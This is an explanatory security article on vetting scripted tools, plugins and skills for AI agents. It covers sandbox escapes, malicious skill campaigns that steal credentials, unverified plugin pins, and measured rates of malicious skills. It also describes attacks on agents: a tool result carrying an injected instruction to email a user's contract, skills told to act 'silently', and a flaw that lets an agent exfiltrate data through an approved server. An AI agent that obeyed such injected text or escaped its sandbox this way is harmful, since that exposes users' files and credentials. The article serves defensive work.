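A sandboxed script's output can still cause harm once a program outside the sandbox uses it. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports on escapes from coding agents' sandboxes that involve a trusted program outside reading the agent's output. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reports a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product, that could let an agent send data to an unapproved server through an approved one.

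AIR, the security company that found the Vercel flaw, had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time and wasn't yet sure how to fix the flaw. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. For a script like `count-words`, which needs no network, an operator can avoid relying on a filter by cutting off all network access.

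## Should scripted tools be handled as third-party code with full privileges?

Isolation protects operators only if they set it up, and many frameworks run scripted tools without it. Unless a boundary outside the script's control prevents it, a cautious operator assumes that a scripted tool can do whatever the host can, and vets the tool like a dependency (a third-party library that a program includes). Careful developers find out who publishes a dependency, pin the version they use, and check what has changed before they update.

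A container can be such a boundary, and so can an interpreter whose maintainers fix escapes. A tool's description can't, because the script's author wrote it. A check inside the host process can't either if the script runs there as ordinary code, because the script can replace the checking function.

### The argument in five steps

1. A script in the host process can use all of the host's access.
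2. Time and resource limits leave that access in place.
3. Operators usually can't tell from a tool's description or a scan what its code will do.
4. Some authors are hostile, and attackers can change an honest author's code after someone has reviewed it.
5. Operators should therefore admit a scripted tool as carefully as any outside code with the host's full access, unless a boundary reduces what it can reach.

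Step 1 is true of a script that runs as an ordinary function of the host, because such a script has ambient authority. The rule exempts scripts in a sound interpreter or container because Step 1 is false for them. Step 2 is true because a script can send a password to a stranger in under a second.

In 2026, several research groups tested steps 3 and 4, which are claims about the tools people install. Step 5 also depends on what the host can reach. Reviewing a script may not be worth the time on a spare computer with no passwords or private files. But most useful agents hold the credentials they need to act for their users.

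### What frameworks tell their users

OpenClaw runs plugins inside the Gateway and tells operators to "treat them as trusted code". In computer security, "trusted" code is code that nothing will stop from doing harm, whether or not it deserves trust, so this advice amounts to handling plugins as third-party code with full privileges. OpenClaw gives the same advice about folders that hold skills.

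In an August 2026 guide for people who maintain Claude Code plugins, the software company Red Hat warns that a plugin gets full access to the user's terminal, files and environment variables, and that the marketplace has "no centralized vetting, no code signing, no runtime sandboxing". Users agree only to the installation, and may not realize that a plugin's instructions can then run a command, which can start a script, which can contact an outside server.

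The *Security* page for Langflow, a visual editor for building agents, also states that developers can run any Python code with full access to the server process, its files and its network. The *Risks* page for n8n, a workflow automation platform, warns that community-made extensions have full access to the machine and "can do anything, including malicious actions".

According to the *Security Policy* of Open WebUI, a self-hosted platform for using language models, tools run Python with the same access as the server, and permission to create them is equivalent to shell access. Ordinary users don't have that permission by default.

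In October 2025, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which publishes security advisories, reported this behavior as a flaw. Open WebUI closed the report the next day without explanation, which it now calls a mistake. ZDI's *(0Day) Open WebUI load_tool_module_by_id Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to a failure to validate user-submitted text. Open WebUI's *CVE-2026-0766* (2026) argues that there is nothing to validate, because "the submission is the program the user asked to have run". ZDI later agreed and withdrew the record on 2 September 2026.

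Open WebUI does treat some problems with tools as vulnerabilities. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45395* describes a missing check that let users replace a tool's code after an administrator had denied them permission to manage tools. The developers fixed it in version 0.9.5. Open WebUI therefore restricts who may write tools, but it doesn't isolate tools from the server. This position is consistent, but it means operators can't count on a security alert when a tool turns out to be malicious.

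Langflow has moved closer to Open WebUI's approach. According to Langflow's *Block custom components*, only administrators can now add custom code by default, including on upgraded installations. An operator can restore the old behavior, which lets every user run code with the server's permissions.

### How many published tools are harmful

Most measurements cover skills, many of which contain no code, so the figures are only a rough guide to scripted tools.

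*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, with 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%) confirmed as malicious. The researchers first used static analysis, which examines files without running them, to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran those in monitored containers that held decoy passwords. The true share could be higher, because they ran only the skills that looked suspicious.

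In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure, classing 338 of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious. One language model read every file in each skill. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and in most cases another model judged what happened. The classifications are model scores, not confirmed attacks, and about a third of the skills with signs of a threat contained openly published hacking tools.

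If a share p of skills is malicious and someone installs n of them at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a user installs 20 skills at random, the chance that at least one is bad is about 3% with the lower estimate and 67% with the higher one. People don't choose skills at random, so neither figure predicts a particular user's risk. But even 3% is high if one bad skill can take every password on the machine.

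These shares can also change quickly because a few publishers account for many of the attacks. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on skills, describes a campaign called ClawHavoc that hit OpenClaw's marketplace soon after it opened. Security researchers identified 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them published by one account. The skills stole model access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and saved browser passwords.

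Many malicious skills also look useful. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 of which hid the attack behind a harmless purpose. Most of these stole credentials or installed malware.

### Harmless tools with more access than they need

Pandey and colleagues found that risky access was far more common than malice:

| What the skill appeared able to do | Share of the 6,309 skills |
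|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Access credentials | 13% |
| At least one sensitive action | 70% |

Among the skills with the most serious exposure, 1,306 appeared harmless in intent and 315 did not. A skill written with harmless intent can still cause damage if an attacker manipulates the agent that uses it or takes over the online repository that holds its source code.

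Some skills also do more than their task requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 68,312 skills and replayed user tasks to check suspicious actions. It confirmed excessive privilege in 6,590 skills, or 9.6%. Slightly more than half of these took unnecessary actions, and the rest collected unnecessary data.

These studies support step 4 of the argument, but they also show that looking only for malicious authors would miss most of the exposure.

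### What descriptions and scans miss

Skill authors can list the tools a skill uses, but few do. Pandey and colleagues could read the settings of 6,061 skills, and only 770 listed any tools. Of those lists, 59% left out something the skill could do. The list doesn't restrict the skill. In at least one major agent, it only removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools.

Scanners work well against attacks they already know. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested several on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. VirusTotal, the malware-scanning service, wrongly flagged only four harmless skills, but it caught 21.6% of the malicious ones. It caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that came from real marketplaces, while most of the others were generated for the test. Since 81% of the malicious marketplace skills came from two accounts, the higher score mainly reflects how well VirusTotal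 recognizes a few campaigns.

Running a tool can also miss attacks. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, reading the files raised threat warnings about 303 skills and running the skills raised warnings about 44, but only 11 skills were in both groups. A test run executes only some of the code, so a script that waits for a particular date or input may look harmless.

Reviewers carefully read every file in 140 skills that the scan had classed as benign and found no missed threats. Because the sample was small, the scan could still have missed threats in as many as 2.1% of the 5,971 skills it classed as benign, or about 125 skills.

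Pandey and colleagues used a scanner built and operated by Metano Labs, which employs several of them. Nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner, and when the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 16% of the verdicts changed. The exact percentages in their results are therefore uncertain, but step 3 holds as long as it allows for full human review.

### When the code changes after review

A review is useful only if the agent runs the reviewed code. Marketplaces for coding agents therefore pin plugins by recording the fingerprint of one reviewed version for the agent to install.

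*Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report from the security company AIR, describes a flaw in four popular coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

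According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin with a malicious one without any action by the user.

The simple repair is for the agent to compare a plugin's code with the pin after downloading it, and stop if they don't match. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell*, published by the news site The Next Web on 21 September, that Anthropic had fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. At that time, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool.

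AIR sells a competing plugin marketplace and says its customers were unaffected, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger. But two of the four vendors changed their software, which supports the central finding. AIR also describes pinning as the industry's standard safeguard, while Red Hat wrote in August that the Claude Code marketplace had no version pinning or content fingerprints. Operators should check whether their own marketplace pins plugins before they rely on pinning.

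Even a verified pin covers only the files it identifies. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills with dependencies, and 99% of those skills left at least one dependency unpinned. A plugin can also call a server run by someone else, who can change what the server returns without changing the plugin.

### "I wrote this script myself"

An operator's own script is first-party code, so the operator has no reason to suspect its author. But its libraries come from other people, and its arguments may come from a web page that an attacker wrote. A script that a coding agent wrote and the operator never read is closer to model-written code than to first-party code.

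The operator has little to check in a script like `count-words`, which uses no libraries and only counts words. A script that puts its argument into a shell command needs the same care no matter who wrote it. The operator can skip questions about the author's motives but should still check the libraries, validate the arguments and limit the credentials.

### "The interpreter already confines it"

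This objection is correct if the interpreter is sound and the host functions are narrow. In that case, treating `count-words` as if it could read every file would waste effort.

However, an interpreter's security record matters more than its description. Monty had a serious break-in during its first bounty, and smolagents' local executor had several recorded escapes. If the interpreter shares the host's process, an escape gives the script the full privileges that the rule assumes. An operator can therefore review each script less strictly, but someone still has to review the host functions and keep the interpreter up to date.

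### "Nobody reads the warnings"

If every tool carries the same warning, people learn to click through it. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence of this habit and doubt that repeated warnings at installation are enough.

Asking for approval during a task has similar problems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Some wrote their own permission rules, while others used an automatic mode or approved actions as they came up. The written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Most of these rules required the system to ask for approval, and participants approved most of the overreach that got through.

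*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol's specification requires hosts to get the user's consent before they run a tool, but that the protocol can't enforce this requirement.

Jiang and colleagues propose four tiers of trust instead of one warning for everything:

1. The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
2. The agent also reads the skill's instructions but can't act on them without separate approval.
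3. The skill can act, but only with approval for each action or inside a restricted sandbox.
4. The skill acts without individual approvals, within permissions set in advance and under monitoring.

Untrusted skills start in tier 1. A skill that behaves reliably in tier 3 can move up to tier 4, and a single safety violation moves it down. The framework has to enforce these moves itself, because a skill's description could contain text meant to persuade the model to promote it.

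The tiers focus attention on the tools that need it, but they have two weaknesses for scripts. The first is that approving each action doesn't limit what a script in the host process can do. Once the user approves the call to `count-words`, the script can open any file without another prompt. For such a script, tier 3 offers protection only if the framework uses a sandbox.

The other weakness is that scripts are promoted for good behavior. A malicious script can behave well until it reaches tier 4, and demoting it after it has stolen a password is too late. A promotion should apply only to the exact version that earned it and should depend on a review of the code as well as the script's record. Jiang and colleagues did not test the tiers they propose, so it is unknown how well the tiers would work.

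### Admitting a tool

Before installing a script, the operator should read it and check that it accesses only what its purpose requires. Red Hat recommends looking for access to files outside the stated task and for any way that data could leave the machine. Reviewers should also check a skill's written instructions for orders to act "silently" or regardless of what the user asked. A word counter doesn't need to read a password file or contact a server, and either would be easy to see in a ten-line script.

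Reading every line of a large plugin is rarely practical. Pandey and colleagues suggest starting with dangerous combinations of capabilities. In their sample, 397 skills had both access to credentials and a way to send data out, few enough for a marketplace to review by hand. If an operator can't review a plugin properly, isolating it is a better use of time than skimming the code.

An allowlist keeps unreviewed tools out. In OpenClaw, operators can name the plugins that may load. They can also use their own program to approve, question or block each installation. OpenClaw doesn't block dangerous code during installation by itself, so these controls are worth setting up. Operators who don't need custom tools in Open WebUI can turn them off.

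The operator should then pin the reviewed version, use an agent that verifies the pin, and turn off automatic updates. An operator who doubts the agent's check can keep a private copy of the reviewed files and install from that.

Each tool should also have credentials that permit only its own job. *MAP* (2026) examines 254 repositories of MCP servers that work with databases, looking for setup instructions that request more privilege than the code needs. A reporting tool, for example, may only need to read data but have a database account that can also change it. If an injected instruction leads the tool to send a command that changes data, the database will accept it, but would reject it if the account were read-only. Limiting credentials works best when tools run in separate processes, since a script in the host process may be able to read other tools' credentials.

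Logs help the operator find out what a tool did. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a guide for plugin developers, recommends keeping audit records and removing personal information from them. The records should go to a separate system, because a malicious script in the host process could alter any log the host can change.

An update is new code, so before installing it, the operator should compare the tool and its libraries with the reviewed versions and repeat the checks. A change in what the tool can access deserves the most attention, even if the publisher calls the update minor.

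### One script in four settings

Suppose an operator downloads `count-words` from a stranger, and the user asks the agent to count the words in an unsigned contract. In two of the settings below, the script can call one host function, which is either harmless or dangerous. The harmless one, `common_words(language)`, accepts only "English" or "French" and returns a fixed list of words to leave out of the count. The dangerous one, `run_shell(command)`, runs any command under the host's account. The container has no access to the operator's folders and holds no passwords.

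| Setting | What a malicious version could do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In the host process, with no restrictions | Read the user's files and passwords, send them to a stranger, and change other tools | Full privileges: review every line, verify the pin, or don't install it |
| In a confined interpreter with `common_words` | Read the contract and return a false result | Limited privileges, as long as the interpreter is sound |
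| In the same interpreter with `run_shell` | Run any command the host's account can run | Full privileges, as in the host process |
| In a container with no network | Read the contract, return a false result, and change files inside the container | Limited privileges, as long as the container is sound |

The two settings with an interpreter differ by a single function, so an operator learns little from hearing that a script is "sandboxed" without also knowing which functions it can call. n8n has a similar feature that runs shell commands on the host, which GitLab's *GHSA-365g-vjw2-grx8* (2025) describes as a security risk unless the operator fully trusts everyone with access to n8n. An operator who needs `run_shell` can have the host run its commands in a container without network access, which limits the script to roughly the access shown in the last row.

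The verdict for `common_words` also depends on where the interpreter runs. n8n executes users' scripts in task runners, which can be internal or external. n8n's *Harden task runners* describes these scripts as secure but recommends further isolation. NVD records a flaw that shows why isolation matters. With internal runners, the default, an attacker could take over the whole n8n host, while with external runners the attacker might reach only other tasks on the same runner. n8n has fixed the flaw, but an operator who keeps valuable credentials on the host should still choose external runners.

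In all four settings, the script's result goes back to the model. A malicious `count-words` could return an instruction to email the contract to a stranger, and the agent may have the network access that the script lacks. The host can prevent this in the interpreter with `common_words` and in the container by rejecting any result that isn't two numbers.
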